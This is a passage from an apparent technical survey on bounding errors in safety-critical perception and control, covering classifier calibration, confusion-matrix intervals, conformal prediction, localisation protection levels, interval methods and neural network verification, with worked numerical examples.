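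The ensemble was the most accurate, but its calibration error was three times that of the single network. Lafage and colleagues attribute this to the altered copies of images they added during training. The ensemble was better at identifying which of its labels were doubtful. When the networks could skip the pixels they were least certain about, the ensemble could label 98.5% of all pixels with an error rate of 5%, against 96.8% for the single network. Gillis and Trappenberg still call ensembles the gold standard, based on two benchmark studies from 2019 and 2020, but they note that the advantage shrinks once the members are properly calibrated.

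Berta and colleagues provide the broadest evidence on correcting scores after training. They tested dozens of methods on nearly 2,000 combinations of model and dataset. Smooth corrections beat those that sort scores into bins, which did well on ECE but often made the predictions worse overall. Correction clearly helped on image classification with several classes, but only 41 of the experiments involved images. The best method there beat about 95% of its competitors in an average experiment, while the uncorrected scores beat fewer than 20%.

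An expected calibration error of 0.016 is good for a classifier but large for bounding a rare failure. If the scores imply a miss rate of 2% and are off by 1.6 percentage points, the true rate could be 0.4% or 3.6%. If a crash requires a miss in each of five independent frames, those two rates give crash probabilities that differ by a factor of 59,000. The error for one kind of obstacle can also be much larger than the average. Scores are good enough to trigger caution, such as slowing down when the network is unsure, but a bound on the probability of failure has to come from counting the classifier's errors.

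### Counting errors state by state

A *confusion matrix* has one row for each true class and one column for each output, and each cell counts how often that class received that output. For a control loop, the rows should be true states or regions of the state space, so that the table estimates the probability Z(o | s) of each output o in each state s. Whoever builds the matrix therefore has to decide which differences between states matter. Using separate rows for pedestrians and vehicles makes visible the problem that was hidden in the pooled count.

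To turn a count into an interval, Scarbro and Mangal use the Clopper–Pearson formula. If the test set contains n frames from state s, and k of them produced output o, the bounds at confidence level 1 − α are

Z⁻ = BetaInv(α/2; k, n − k + 1)

Z⁺ = BetaInv(1 − α/2; k + 1, n − k)

BetaInv(q; a, b) is the value below which a beta distribution with parameters a and b has a share q of its probability, and any spreadsheet can compute it. For 20 misses in 1,000 frames at 95% confidence, α is 0.05, and the formula gives

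Z⁻ = BetaInv(0.025; 20, 981) = 0.0123

Z⁺ = BetaInv(0.975; 21, 980) = 0.0307

In the five-frame example, the bounds on the miss rate are 0.0123 and 0.0307. A test of 1,000 independent frames would have a 2.5% chance of producing 20 or more misses if the true rate were 0.0123, and the same chance of producing 20 or fewer if it were 0.0307. If the test produces no misses, the lower bound is zero and the upper bound is 1 − (α/2)^(1/n), which is 0.0037 for 1,000 frames.

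Scarbro and Mangal use the Clopper–Pearson interval because its coverage never falls below the stated confidence level, which the proof of their guarantee requires. The Wilson interval is a popular, narrower alternative, but for some true error rates and sample sizes it contains the true rate less often than the stated level.

Splitting the 1,000 obstacle frames by kind of obstacle gives:

| Obstacle | Frames | Misses | 95% interval for the miss rate | Chance of five misses at the upper end |
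|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1,000 | 20 | 1.2% to 3.1% | 2.7 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Vehicle | 900 | 2 | 0.03% to 0.80% | 3.3 × 10⁻¹¹ |
| Pedestrian | 100 | 18 | 11% to 27% | 1.4 × 10⁻³ |

The pedestrian interval lies entirely above the pooled one. The pooled interval is a valid bound for a random obstacle from the same mixture, but it is far too low when the obstacle is a pedestrian. Each row is also an average, so the miss rate may vary within it.

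Having a separate row for each state also lets the analyst keep the same table when the controller changes. A new controller changes how often the car gets into each state, which alters the classifier's overall error rate and can invalidate its calibration. But as Scarbro and Mangal note, it doesn't change the probability of each output in a given state.

### Making all the intervals hold at once

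A failure calculation uses the whole table, so a single wrong interval can invalidate the result. Scarbro and Mangal test their method on TaxiNet, a benchmark in which a network uses camera images to estimate a taxiing aircraft's position relative to the runway centreline. There are 16 states (five lateral positions times three headings, plus a failure state) and 16 possible network outputs, so the table has 256 entries. If each interval had up to a 5% chance of being wrong, up to about 13 would be wrong on average.

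The standard remedy is the *union bound*: the probability that at least one interval is wrong is no more than the sum of their separate probabilities of being wrong. To keep the total below 5%, the analyst sets α to 0.05/256, or about 0.0002, for each entry. Applied to 20 misses in 1,000, the correction changes the result as follows:

| Confidence | Interval for the miss rate | Chance of five misses at the upper end |
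|---|---|---|
| 95% for this entry alone | 0.0123 to 0.0307 | 2.7 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 95% for all 256 entries together | 0.0075 to 0.0420 | 1.3 × 10⁻⁷ |

The interval becomes almost twice as wide, and the bound on the risk of a crash nearly five times as high. Returning to the original width would take about 3.6 times as many frames. A table with ten times as many entries would widen each interval by only about another 15%.

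Splitting the data among states loosens the bounds much more. If the analyst spreads 1,000 frames evenly over 16 states, each state gets about 62. At the corrected confidence level, an output that never occurs in those 62 frames could still have a probability of up to 14%. A finer table describes the errors more accurately, but each row needs its own frames, and frames for dangerous states are usually the hardest to collect.

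The union bound holds however the errors in the intervals depend on each other, which also makes it somewhat conservative. Assuming independence would barely help, because α for each entry would rise only from 0.000195 to 0.000200, and the assumption would be false for entries in the same row, which share the same frames. Using the fact that each row must sum to one is more promising. With two outputs, for example, the interval for "detected" is one minus the interval for "missed", so one interval covers both.

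### Bounds for a particular situation

The same kind of interval can support decisions while the car is driving. An *uncertainty wrapper* is software around a network that attaches a statistically justified error bound to each output. *Architectural patterns for handling runtime uncertainty of data-driven models in safety-critical perception* (Groß, Adler and colleagues, 2022) defines certainty as a lower bound on the probability that the output is correct, at a stated confidence level, and uncertainty as one minus that bound. If the network misclassifies 20 of 1,000 labelled frames from the current conditions, a one-sided 95% bound gives a certainty of 97.1% and an uncertainty of 2.9%.

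An uncertainty of 100% means that the evidence supports no claim about whether the output is right, not that the output is certainly wrong. A softmax score can't express this difference, and neither can the 50:50 probability assigned to an untested coin.

Groß and colleagues apply the idea to a car that follows another and estimates how much grip the leading car has. If the estimate is too low, the system underestimates how hard the leader can brake and follows too closely. One design replaces the estimate with the highest possible grip whenever the uncertainty exceeds a limit. Another uses the uncertainty for each possible grip value to select a value high enough to keep the uncertainty within the limit. In both designs, the limit can depend on the situation. For example, it can be looser at low speed, when a collision would do less harm.

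A wrapper can only group frames by things the car can measure, such as rain or speed, because it has no access to the true state. If pedestrians and vehicles appear in the same weather, they get the same bound, and the average again hides the high miss rate for pedestrians.

### Sets of labels from conformal prediction

*Conformal prediction* produces a set of labels that contains the true one at a chosen rate. It works with any classifier, however poor its scores. The common *split* version uses labelled images that the network has not seen in training, called the calibration set. With 99 such images and a target of 90%, it works as follows:

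1. For each of the 99 images, compute one minus the softmax score of the true class. A large value means that the network gave the right answer a low score.
2. Sort the 99 values and take the 90th smallest as the threshold q.
3. For a new image, compute one minus the softmax score of every class, and keep each class for which the result is at most q.

Suppose q is 0.7, so the set keeps every class with a softmax score of at least 0.3. An image with scores of 0.55 for "vehicle", 0.35 for "pedestrian" and 0.10 for "clear" gets the set {vehicle, pedestrian}, and a cautiously designed car would prepare for both. An image with a score of 0.96 for "vehicle" gets only {vehicle}.

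The guarantee comes from counting ranks. The new image's value for its true class and the 99 old values make 100 values. If the images are *exchangeable*, meaning that the order in which they were drawn carries no information, the new value is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100. The set contains the true class exactly when the new value is no larger than q. Without ties, this happens for ranks 1 to 90, so the probability is 90/100. Ties can only raise it. The threshold is the 90th of the 99 old values because the new image counts as the hundredth case.

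For n calibration images and an error rate α, the threshold is the value at position ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉, where the brackets mean rounding up. If that position is greater than n, the set must include every class. With 99 images, the highest coverage target that gives a useful set is 99%. A target error rate of one in a million needs at least 999,999 images, so conformal prediction is still limited by the shortage of data for rare events.

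The 90% is also an average over possible calibration sets. About 6% of sets of 99 images give a threshold so low that the true coverage is below 85%. An analyst who wants the nested form of claim, with a separate confidence level for the data, has to choose a higher threshold. Taking the 95th smallest value instead of the 90th gives at least 90% coverage with about 97% confidence.

### Coverage for each class

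Gillis and Trappenberg warn that average coverage doesn't imply coverage for any particular group. In a test set with 900 vehicles and 100 pedestrians, a method can reach 90% coverage by covering every vehicle and no pedestrians. The calibrated detector has the same problem for the same reason.

*Class-conditional* conformal prediction uses a separate threshold for each class. The analyst computes the pedestrian threshold from images of pedestrians only, and a new image's set includes "pedestrian" if its value for that class is below this threshold. The rank argument applies within each class, so at least 90% of pedestrians get a set that includes "pedestrian", however rare pedestrians are. In a detector with only the classes "obstacle" and "clear", this means setting the detection threshold low enough that the detector misses at most the chosen share of obstacles.

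Each class now needs enough calibration images of its own. A target of 99% requires at least 99 images per class, or 1,584 for a system with 16 states. Classes that the network classifies poorly also get low thresholds for inclusion, so they appear in more sets, and the car brakes more often for pedestrians who aren't there. The method can't set a separate threshold for each image, because the same image almost never occurs twice and there is nothing to count.

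*Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues, 2025) applies conformal prediction to an aircraft taxiing system, using sets of possible aircraft states instead of sets of labels. Each set contains the true state with probability at least 1 − α, on average over new pairs of image and state from the same distribution as the calibration data. The sets determine which actions the aircraft may take. But those actions affect which states come next, so the system can move away from the distribution on which the guarantee depends.

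### Networks that output sets of distributions

Some classifiers produce a range for the probability of each class, which appears to be what an interval-probability model needs. A *credal* classifier does this by outputting a credal set, which is a set of probability distributions over the classes. The simplest way to get one is to keep the outputs of an ensemble's members separate instead of averaging them. If five networks give "pedestrian" scores of 2%, 3%, 4%, 5% and 8%, the range is 2% to 8%.

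*Random-set* classifiers assign probability to groups of classes. A network might give 0.7 to {vehicle}, 0.1 to {pedestrian} and 0.2 to {vehicle, pedestrian}, where the 0.2 is not divided between the two classes. The probability of a pedestrian is then at least 0.1 and at most 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.3. The lower bounds are called a *belief function*. A belief function is equivalent to a credal set, and *A Unified Evaluation Framework for Epistemic Predictions* (2025) uses this equivalence to put random-set classifiers, ensembles and Bayesian networks on a common scale. *Epistemic Deep Learning* (2025) compares a random-set network with ensembles, a Bayesian network and a network that computes lower and upper probabilities directly, all built on the same architecture.

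Gillis and Trappenberg describe credal deep ensembles, whose members output intervals, as better than ordinary ensembles at recognising unfamiliar images and about equally good on familiar ones. That makes them useful for deciding when a system should be careful. But these results don't show that the true probability lies within the interval, and ordinary test data can hardly show it, since each image usually has one label and no observable probability.

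Credal Bayesian networks show how much the intervals depend on the engineer's choices. They combine several Bayesian networks with different priors and take all mixtures of their predictions. According to *probly* (2026), a software library for such methods, the original publication lists no settings for the priors, so the library's developers chose their own. For CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, they used ten priors with a mean of zero and standard deviations from 0.1 to 3.0, and averaged 20 samples from each network. *Efficient Credal Prediction through Decalibration* (2026) implements the same method with random prior means between −1 and 1, standard deviations between 0.1 and 2, and a single sample from each network. The two versions can give different intervals for the same image, and neither interval has a confidence level.

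Credal and random-set intervals therefore come with no guarantee of their own, and using them directly in an interval Markov model would not provide one. The intervals also bound the probability of a class given the image, while the model needs the probability of an output given the state. An analyst can still use such a classifier by giving each possible output, including "vehicle or pedestrian", its own column in the confusion matrix and bounding how often that output occurs in each state.

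### What each output can feed into

| Output | What it describes | Guarantee | Use in a later calculation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax score, with or without temperature scaling | Chance of each class, given the image | None; labelled data can show calibration on average | Estimate of the current state; trigger for caution |
| Ensemble, Bayesian network or dropout sampling | The same, plus the disagreement between predictions | None | Trigger for caution |
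| Confusion matrix for each state | Observed frequency of each output, given the state | None for a finite sample | Fixed probabilities in a Markov model |
| Clopper–Pearson intervals with the union bound | Range for the chance of each output, given the state | All ranges hold at the stated confidence level | Interval Markov model |
| Uncertainty wrapper | Upper bound on the chance of error in measured conditions | Holds at the stated confidence level for those conditions on average | Replacing a doubtful estimate with a worst-case value |
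| Conformal set with one threshold | Possible classes | Contains the truth at the chosen rate on average | Set model that may fail at that average rate |
| Class-conditional conformal set | Possible classes | Contains the truth at the chosen rate within each class | Set model with a separate failure rate for each class |
| Credal or random-set classifier | Range for the chance of each class, given the image | None | Trigger for caution; extra outputs in a confusion matrix |

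## Bounding the position error of a localiser

A localiser estimates where a vehicle is and usually which way it faces, which together make up its *pose*. The estimate is almost never exactly right, so engineers bound how far off it can be. Counting errors, as for a classifier, would give an error rate near 100%. To find a bound, engineers either assume a probability distribution for the error and calculate the probability that it exceeds a safe distance, or give each measurement a range and work out which positions fit all the ranges.

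### Standard deviations and tails

In the probabilistic approach, each sensor or network supplies a mean, which is its best estimate, and a standard deviation σ. For several coordinates at once, a *covariance matrix* replaces σ. It contains the variance (σ²) of each coordinate and describes how errors in different coordinates go together. To combine independent measurements z₁, …, zₙ of the same position, a filter weights each one by its *precision*, 1/σ²:

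estimate = Σ (zᵢ / σᵢ²) / Σ (1 / σᵢ²)

variance of the estimate = 1 / Σ (1 / σᵢ²)

Suppose a camera puts a car 2.9 m from the kerb with a σ of 0.2 m, and a satellite receiver puts it at 3.5 m with a σ of 0.6 m. The combined estimate is 2.96 m with a σ of 0.19 m. A *Kalman filter* repeats this calculation at every step and treats the position predicted from the car's last position and motion as one more measurement.

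If the errors follow a normal distribution, the probability of an error larger than L is 2[1 − Φ(L/σ)], where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The position error of the car in the example would exceed a margin of 0.8 m about once in 40,000 estimates, or about once in 2,300 if the real standard deviation were 20% larger than the reported one. The position estimate would look just as good, because a modest mistake in σ mainly affects the probability of large errors.

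A *particle filter* tracks thousands of weighted guesses of the robot's position, called particles, so it doesn't have to assume a normal distribution. But the area covered by the particles is guaranteed to contain the robot only if there are infinitely many of them, as Li and colleagues point out in *Set-theoretic Localization for Mobile Robots with Infrastructure-based Sensing*.

### Protection levels

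Aviation has used bounds on satellite positioning error for decades, because a crew descending through cloud can't check the aircraft's position by eye. Three quantities define what aviation calls *integrity*. The *alert limit* is the largest position error that the operation can tolerate. The *integrity risk* is the probability that the error exceeds this limit without a warning. The *protection level* is an error bound that the receiver computes in flight so that the probability of the error exceeding it unnoticed is no more than the permitted integrity risk. If the protection level is below the alert limit, the crew can use the position. Otherwise the receiver marks the position as unavailable and the crew switches to another instrument. A protection level is therefore an error interval with a stated probability of failing.

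Receivers calculate with normal distributions, although real errors often have heavier tails. Engineers compensate by *overbounding*, which means replacing the measured standard deviation with a larger one, chosen so that the normal distribution gives large errors at least their real probability. Bruce DeCleene showed in 2000 that combining the overbounds of independent errors gives an overbound for their sum if each error distribution is symmetric, single-peaked and centred on zero. Engineers can therefore overbound each satellite's error separately.

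Suppose 99% of a vision network's errors have a standard deviation of 1 pixel and the other 1% have a standard deviation of 5 pixels. The overall standard deviation is 1.11 pixels. Under a normal distribution with that standard deviation, the probability of an error beyond 5 pixels is 7 in a million, but the real probability is about 3 in a thousand, some 450 times higher. An overbound that holds down to a probability of one in 100,000 needs a standard deviation of about 3.7 pixels. Finding this number requires knowing the tail. By the rule of three, checking a probability of 10⁻⁵ takes about 300,000 independent error samples.

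Overbounding deals with noise, but a satellite's clock can also jump, and no reasonable standard deviation covers that. *Receiver Autonomous Integrity Monitoring* (RAIM) tests for such faults by using more satellites than the receiver needs to compute a position. The receiver finds the best-fitting position and compares each measurement with the value expected at that position. It divides each difference, or *residual*, by its standard deviation and adds up the squares. Without a fault, the sum follows a chi-squared distribution, so an improbably large sum indicates a fault. Some faults hardly change the sum because a wrong position fits the faulty measurements well. The protection level has to cover the worst fault that the test could miss.

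### From satellites to runway corners

A camera can replace satellite navigation if the positions of some landmarks are known. In *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System*, Valentin, Katz and colleagues (2025) trained networks to find the four corners of a runway in an image and to give a standard deviation for each coordinate. A solver then finds the aircraft pose from which the corners would appear closest to the predicted points, giving less weight to uncertain corners. The most accurate of three networks had a mean error of half a pixel on 1,261 validation images. The one they used for the remaining tests had a mean error of 0.8 pixels. It was slightly overconfident, so they suggest increasing its standard deviations by about 20% for safety-critical use.

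Valentin and colleagues also tested fault detection. In a common failure, the network places the far end of the runway too close, in one example by 184 m. No aircraft pose fits both the correctly placed near corners and the misplaced far ones, so the residuals are large. When the researchers shifted the far end by 184 m in the network's predictions for all the validation images, the faulty cases separated clearly from the normal ones. Detection gets worse as the corner errors become more correlated. If all the corners shift together, a slightly different pose can fit them perfectly, and the test does not detect the fault.

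*From Keypoints to Predictive Distributions* (2026) adds standard deviations to an existing detector's output without retraining the detector. It attributes their good calibration on runway images partly to the constrained geometry and the small number of hidden corners.

The fault test alone doesn't bound the remaining error. Bruvik, Valentin and colleagues (2026), in *Protection Levels for Vision-Based Pose Estimation*, add the bound, which for each coordinate of the pose is

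protection level = g × λ + k × σ

The first term covers undetected faults. λ is the largest effect a fault can have on the residuals while still going undetected with the permitted probability. The slope g converts λ into a position error, using the fault direction that moves the pose most for a given effect on the residuals. The second term covers noise, where σ is the standard deviation of the coordinate and k is the number of standard deviations that matches noise's share of the permitted risk.

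Bruvik and colleagues simulated a camera approaching a runway 50 m wide and 3 km long, with noise of 1 pixel and a permitted integrity risk of 10⁻⁵. At a distance of 2 km, the protection level along the approach was over 700 m. The sideways and vertical levels were between 24 m, about half the runway's width, and 52 m. When they assumed the aircraft's orientation was known, for example from inertial sensors, the levels fell to under 140 m along the approach, about 2.5 m sideways and 6 m vertically. Increasing the number of landmarks from 4 to 30 also reduced the level along the approach at 1 km, from over 400 m to under 26 m.

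These figures depend on an assumed fault rate. Years of monitoring support the fault probabilities for satellites, but Bruvik and colleagues acknowledge that no such record exists for networks that locate runway corners. They assume that each corner is faulty in one image in 10,000, independently of the others. With half the risk budget set aside for faults, the test can then be allowed to miss one fault in 80. With only four corners and an unknown orientation, the method cannot cover two faults at once. If the true fault rate were one in 100, two or more corners would be faulty in about 6 images in 10,000, 60 times the whole risk budget. Independence seems the weakest assumption here, because misplacing the far end of the runway, as in Valentin and colleagues' example, moves two corners together. *Visual Measurement Integrity Monitoring for UAV Localization* (2019) similarly assumes, for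 drones, that no more than one faulty image feature remains after the outlier test.

A method that learns its error model from data has so far supported only much weaker claims. *Data-Driven Protection Levels for Camera and 3D Map-based Safe Urban Localization* (Gupta and Gao, 2021) computes protection levels for a network that locates a camera in a city. At an integrity risk of 1%, a thousand times higher than the 10⁻⁵ in the runway simulation, the bounds failed no more often than permitted. At lower risk settings, either the failure rate did not fall accordingly or the bounds and false alarms increased sharply.

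### Positions that fit every range

Set-based localisation starts from error intervals, which Calafiore argues are easier to obtain in practice than a full error distribution. The localiser must then find every position that fits all the intervals.

*Set inversion*, which Luc Jaulin and Éric Walter introduced in 1993, does this by dividing up the map. Suppose a robot measures a distance of 5 m, accurate to ±0.3 m, to a beacon at the origin. The algorithm takes a box of candidate positions and computes the range of distances from the beacon to points in the box:

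- The box with x and y both between 0 and 1 m gives distances from 0 to 1.41 m. None is in [4.7, 5.3], so the algorithm discards the box.
- The box with x and y both between 3.5 and 3.6 m gives distances from 4.95 to 5.09 m. All are in [4.7, 5.3], so the algorithm keeps the box.
- The box with x and y both between 3 and 4 m gives distances from 4.24 to 5.66 m. Some fit and some don't, so the algorithm splits the box in two and tests each half.

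The algorithm stops splitting undecided boxes when they reach a chosen minimum size, and keeps them too. The kept boxes contain every position consistent with the measurement, including the true position if the ±0.3 m error bound is correct. With several beacons, a position must be consistent with the measurement from each one.

Splitting becomes slow in many dimensions because the number of boxes grows quickly. *Constraint propagation* reduces the work by shrinking a box without splitting it. If a landmark's x-coordinate is in [9.97, 10.03] and the robot measures the landmark as 6.7 to 7.3 m further along the x-axis, the robot's x-coordinate must be in [9.97 − 7.3, 10.03 − 6.7] = [2.67, 3.33]. The algorithm removes everything outside this range, uses the smaller range in the next equation, and repeats until no range shrinks further. It never removes a position that satisfies all the equations.

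Interval methods can give bounds much larger than necessary. If x is in [0, 1], interval arithmetic puts x − x in [−1, 1], because it treats the two occurrences of x as unrelated. Boxes aligned with the map's axes also add excess area. Enclosing a square that has turned by 45° takes a box with twice its area. Over many steps, this excess can accumulate until the bound, though still correct, is too large to be useful.

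One outlier can exclude the true position from the intersection or leave the intersection empty. The *relaxed intersection* instead keeps every position that fits at least n − q of the n measurements, where q is the number of wrong measurements the engineer chooses to tolerate. If at most q are wrong, the true position fits at least n − q measurements, so the relaxed intersection contains it. The algorithm doesn't have to identify the wrong measurements.

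### Four readings

Suppose four sensors measure a car's distance from the kerb in metres, each accurate to ±0.5 m. Their readings of 2.5, 2.9, 3.1 and 7.5 give the intervals [2.0, 3.0], [2.4, 3.4], [2.6, 3.6] and [7, 8]. The relaxed intersection depends on how many wrong readings the engineer allows:

| Wrong readings allowed | Remaining positions (m) |
|---|---|
| 0 | None |
| 1 | [2.6, 3.0] |
| 2 | [2.4, 3.4] |
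| 3 | [2.0, 3.6] and [7, 8] |

The strict intersection is empty, so at least one interval is wrong. Allowing one outlier gives a useful range 40 cm wide. If each reading is wrong with probability 1%, independently of the others, more than one of the four is wrong about once in 1,700 cases, and more than two about once in 250,000. Allowing more outliers strengthens the guarantee but widens the range.

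Taking ±0.5 m as three standard deviations in the normal model gives σ = 0.167 m for each reading. The four readings therefore get equal weight, and their average is 4.0 m with a standard deviation of 0.083 m. Three standard deviations either side give [3.75, 4.25] m, which overlaps none of the four intervals. The range is this narrow because the variance formula uses only the sensors' standard deviations, not the spread of the readings, so four readings of 4.0 m would have given the same range.

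This comparison is unfair to the probabilistic approach, because practical filters use *gating*: they compare each reading with the predicted position and reject it if the difference is improbably large. If the prediction is 2.8 m with a standard deviation of 0.1 m, the reading of 7.5 m is 24 standard deviations away once sensor noise is included. A residual test, as in RAIM, also detects the outlier and needs no prediction. The sum of squares is 595, while a fault-free sum would exceed 26 only once in 100,000 cases. Without the outlier, the average is 2.83 m and the three-standard-deviation range is [2.54, 3.12], slightly wider than the relaxed intersection.

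Gating relies on a good prediction. If the filter had started at 7.4 m with a standard deviation of 0.1 m, it would have accepted the faulty reading and rejected the three good ones. A slowly growing fault can also shift the prediction with it, so that the faulty readings never fail the test.

Intervals can also be wrong without warning. Suppose the car is 3.2 m from the kerb, so the first sensor's error is 0.7 m and its ±0.5 m bound is wrong. Two of the four readings are now wrong, but the engineer has allowed for only one. The relaxed intersection is still [2.6, 3.0], which excludes the true position, and because the set isn't empty, there is no sign of a problem. The gated average also misses 3.2 m, but the normal model still gives positions that far out a small probability, while the set model treats them as impossible. A controller that relies on the set may then steer into space it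 wrongly treats as free.

According to *Stability of Linear Set-Membership Filters With Respect to Initial Conditions* (2022), a set-based filter that starts from a wrong initial range can produce an empty set when it processes a later measurement. An empty set is a useful warning because it proves that an assumption is false, but it may come too late or not at all.

### Conformal regions for poses

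Conformal prediction, which chooses thresholds from past errors, can provide error sets for a network without assuming that the errors are normally distributed. *Object Pose Estimation with Statistical Guarantees* (Yang and Pavone, 2023) applies it to the image points from which a solver calculates a pose, then converts the sets of possible image points into a set of possible poses.

For the runway corners, we can calibrate a single radius on 99 images. We find the largest of the four corner errors in each image and take the 90th smallest of these 99 values as the radius. In a new image, we draw a circle of this radius around each predicted corner. If all 100 images are exchangeable, the four circles all contain their true corners with probability at least 90%. We use the largest error in each image because separate 90% guarantees for the four circles would ensure only a 60% probability that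 all four are right. The pose region consists of every pose from which all four corners would appear inside their circles. It contains the true pose whenever the circles contain the true corners, so its probability of containing the true pose is also at least 90%. Finding the region is again a set inversion problem.

Unlike the runway protection levels, this guarantee doesn't require the corner errors to be independent. If haze shifts all the corners together, the calibration errors include that effect, as long as haze is as common in the calibration images as in operation. As with sets of labels, the guarantee is only an average over images, and a target of 10⁻⁵ needs about 100,000 calibration images. A protection level reaches that target by assuming a distribution and a fault rate. Successive images from one landing also resemble each other, so a failure in one frame is likely to continue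 into the next.

### Comparisons on the same data

*Interval-based Robot Localization with Uncertainty Evaluation* (Jiang, Ehambram and Wagner, 2022) compares a probabilistic method with an interval method, using a simulated robot that moves around a square corridor, 10 m by 10 m, and measures distances and angles to known landmarks. The probabilistic method used a *factor graph*, which finds the poses that best fit all the measurements together. It took the distance measurements to have a standard deviation of 0.1 m. The interval method bounded their error at three times that, ±0.3 m, and set bounds for the angles and the map in the same way.

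| Simulated error | Interval boxes | 99% probability ellipses |
|---|---|---|
| Normal errors, as assumed | Always contained the true position | Always contained it, and were much smaller |
| All distances 0.1 m too long | Always contained it | Shifted and no longer contained it |
| All distances 0.2 m too long | Always contained it | Mostly even further from it |
| Landmarks anywhere within 3 cm of their mapped positions | Always contained it | Missed it at some points |

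A constant error harms the probabilistic method because averaging reduces only random errors. Averaging sixteen readings reduces the standard deviation of their random error from 0.1 m to 0.025 m, so a constant error of 0.1 m equals four standard deviations of the average.

However, the test favours intervals, because both constant errors were smaller than the ±0.3 m that the interval method allowed for, while the factor graph assumed no constant error. An engineer who suspected a constant error could have added it to the factor graph as another unknown. A constant error of 0.5 m would have violated the interval method's assumption too. The experiment shows that wide bounds tolerate an unsuspected error of moderate size, but it cannot show how often real sensor errors stay within those bounds.

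In *Interval-Based Visual-LiDAR Sensor Fusion*, Voges and Wagner (2021) combined a camera with a lidar, a laser scanner that measures distances. They set intervals for the errors of both sensors and for the error in their alignment, which established methods often ignore. On real data, their bounds detected faults in an established method in three out of ten cases. *Interval-based Visual-Inertial LiDAR SLAM with Anchoring Poses* (Ehambram, Voges and colleagues, 2022), from the same group, extends this approach to building a map while driving. There too, the result is guaranteed only if the sensors stay within their error limits.

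Ehambram (2023), in *Localization in Urban Environments*, tested a combination of both approaches on a car with cameras, a lidar, a satellite receiver and a map of building outlines. The interval part removes every pose that would put the car inside a building, send a laser beam through a wall or place the car more than 50 m from the position given by the satellite receiver. The remaining poses form the *feasible set*. On a straight street, the walls limit only the car's sideways position, and the feasible set grew to almost 45 m in length. At one right-angled turn, it shrank from 53 m to less than 20 m. Matching the laser points to particular building fronts gives a second, smaller set, but the matching can be wrong.

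Ehambram drove two routes and processed each 20 times with a volunteer-made map and 20 times with a more accurate one:

| Route and map | Feasible set (average size) | Contained the true position | Smaller set (average size) | Contained the true position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First route, volunteer map | 11.9 × 16.9 m | 100% | 3.6 × 9.2 m | 85% |
| First route, accurate map | 6.9 × 9.3 m | 100% | 3.0 × 6.6 m | 99% |
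| Second route, volunteer map | 10.0 × 14.3 m | 100% | 4.0 × 7.7 m | 92% |
| Second route, accurate map | 7.8 × 11.3 m | 100% | 3.9 × 7.3 m | 96% |

The feasible set always contained the car's true position but was too large to tell which lane the car was in. The 80 runs reuse recordings of only two drives, so they are much weaker evidence than 80 separate drives would be. When Ehambram estimated the car's motion from its cameras and lidar, the normal model's 99.9% region contained the true pose less than 99.9% of the time, while the interval bounds always contained it but were much larger.

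Intervals also helped the particle filter find the car. Restricted to the feasible set, a filter with at most 500 particles brought its average error below 5 m after 80 m of driving on the first route. A standard particle filter that started with 20,000 particles needed 378 m on average and never reached that accuracy in one run out of 20. The combination was less steady afterwards because it kept jumping to positions that briefly fitted better. On one drive from KITTI, a public collection of driving recordings, its average error after that point was 11.9 m, against 5.9 m for the standard filter.

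Interval bounds can fail when their inputs are less reliable. *Hybrid Interval-Probabilistic Localization in Building Maps* reports that its sets contained the true pose in more than 99% of frames. At ten frames a second, a 1% failure rate would still mean a wrong bound every ten seconds on average. On the KITTI drives, Ehambram's feasible set contained the recorded position in 73% to 100% of frames, depending on the drive. He considers these figures untrustworthy because the recorded positions don't line up with the volunteer map. But a car navigating by a shifted map has the same mismatch, and its bounds hold only if the map's intervals are wide enough to include the shift.

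## Bounding what a learned policy will do

A bound on the position error limits the position estimates a policy can receive, but not what the policy will do with them. A trained policy is usually a fixed function, but an analyst can still be unsure of its behaviour. The input may lie anywhere in a range, training could have produced different weights, and the vehicle will meet environments in which nobody has tested it.

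### Uncertain inputs

Suppose a car is 2.8 m from the kerb and its localiser is accurate to ±0.2 m. The policy may receive any estimate from 2.6 to 3.0 m, and an engineer wants to show that the steering command is acceptable for every one. Testing a thousand of these estimates would leave those in between unchecked. *Neural network verification* covers the whole range by proving a set claim of the form "for every input x in the set T, the output f(x) is in the set S".

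The simplest method is *interval bound propagation*. Each neuron in a typical network adds up its weighted inputs and a constant, then applies a function such as the ReLU, relu(z) = max(0, z). Interval arithmetic turns ranges for the inputs into a range for the sum. Since the ReLU never decreases, applying it to both ends of that range gives the range of the neuron's output. The analyst repeats this layer by layer, and the last layer gives a range for the action.

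The ranges can be much too wide, even for a network with two neurons. Take y = relu(x + 1) − relu(x), with x between 0 and 1:

- x + 1 is in [1, 2], and so is relu(x + 1).
- x is in [0, 1], and so is relu(x).
- The difference is in [1 − 1, 2 − 0] = [0, 2].

In fact y is always exactly 1. The calculated range is too wide because the calculation allows x to be 0 in one term and 1 in the other. This is the *dependency problem*, which also widens the sets in interval localisation. Cutting the input range into k equal pieces and treating each separately narrows the answer to [1 − 1/k, 1 + 1/k], so an accuracy of 0.01 requires 100 pieces. For a network with five inputs, 100 pieces per input would make ten billion boxes.

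In *linear relaxation*, the analyst bounds each neuron by two straight-line functions of x instead of two numbers, which preserves the neurons' dependence on their shared input. When x is in [0, 1], neither ReLU changes its argument, so y = (x + 1) − x = 1 and the excess disappears.

It gets harder when a neuron's argument can have either sign. If z runs from a negative l to a positive u, the graph of relu(z) has a kink at zero. It lies below the straight line from (l, 0) to (u, u) and above the line αz for any α between 0 and 1. Let x in the example now run from −2 to 1, so that both neurons can switch. Then

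y ≤ (2/3)(x + 2) − αx

With α = 2/3 the x cancels, which leaves y ≤ 4/3. With α = 0 the bound would be 2, the same as with plain intervals, so modern verifiers search for good slopes. The same reasoning gives the lower bound y ≥ −1/3. The true range is [0, 1], the relaxation gives [−1/3, 4/3], and plain intervals give [−1, 2].

*Branch-and-bound* removes the remaining looseness in the bounds by splitting the problem at the kinks. If x ≤ 0, the second neuron outputs 0, so y = relu(x + 1), which is in [0, 1]. If x ≥ 0, both neurons are active and y = 1. Together, the two cases give the exact range, [0, 1], after one split. In a larger network, the verifier drops each branch in which the bounds already prove the property, splits the others again, and stops early if it finds an input that violates the property. In the worst case, n neurons that can switch lead to 2ⁿ branches, or about 10⁹⁰ for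 300 neurons, so the order of splitting matters a great deal. Davis (2026) reports consistent speed-ups in two verifiers from testing the effect of possible splits before choosing one.

### The size of network that verifiers can handle

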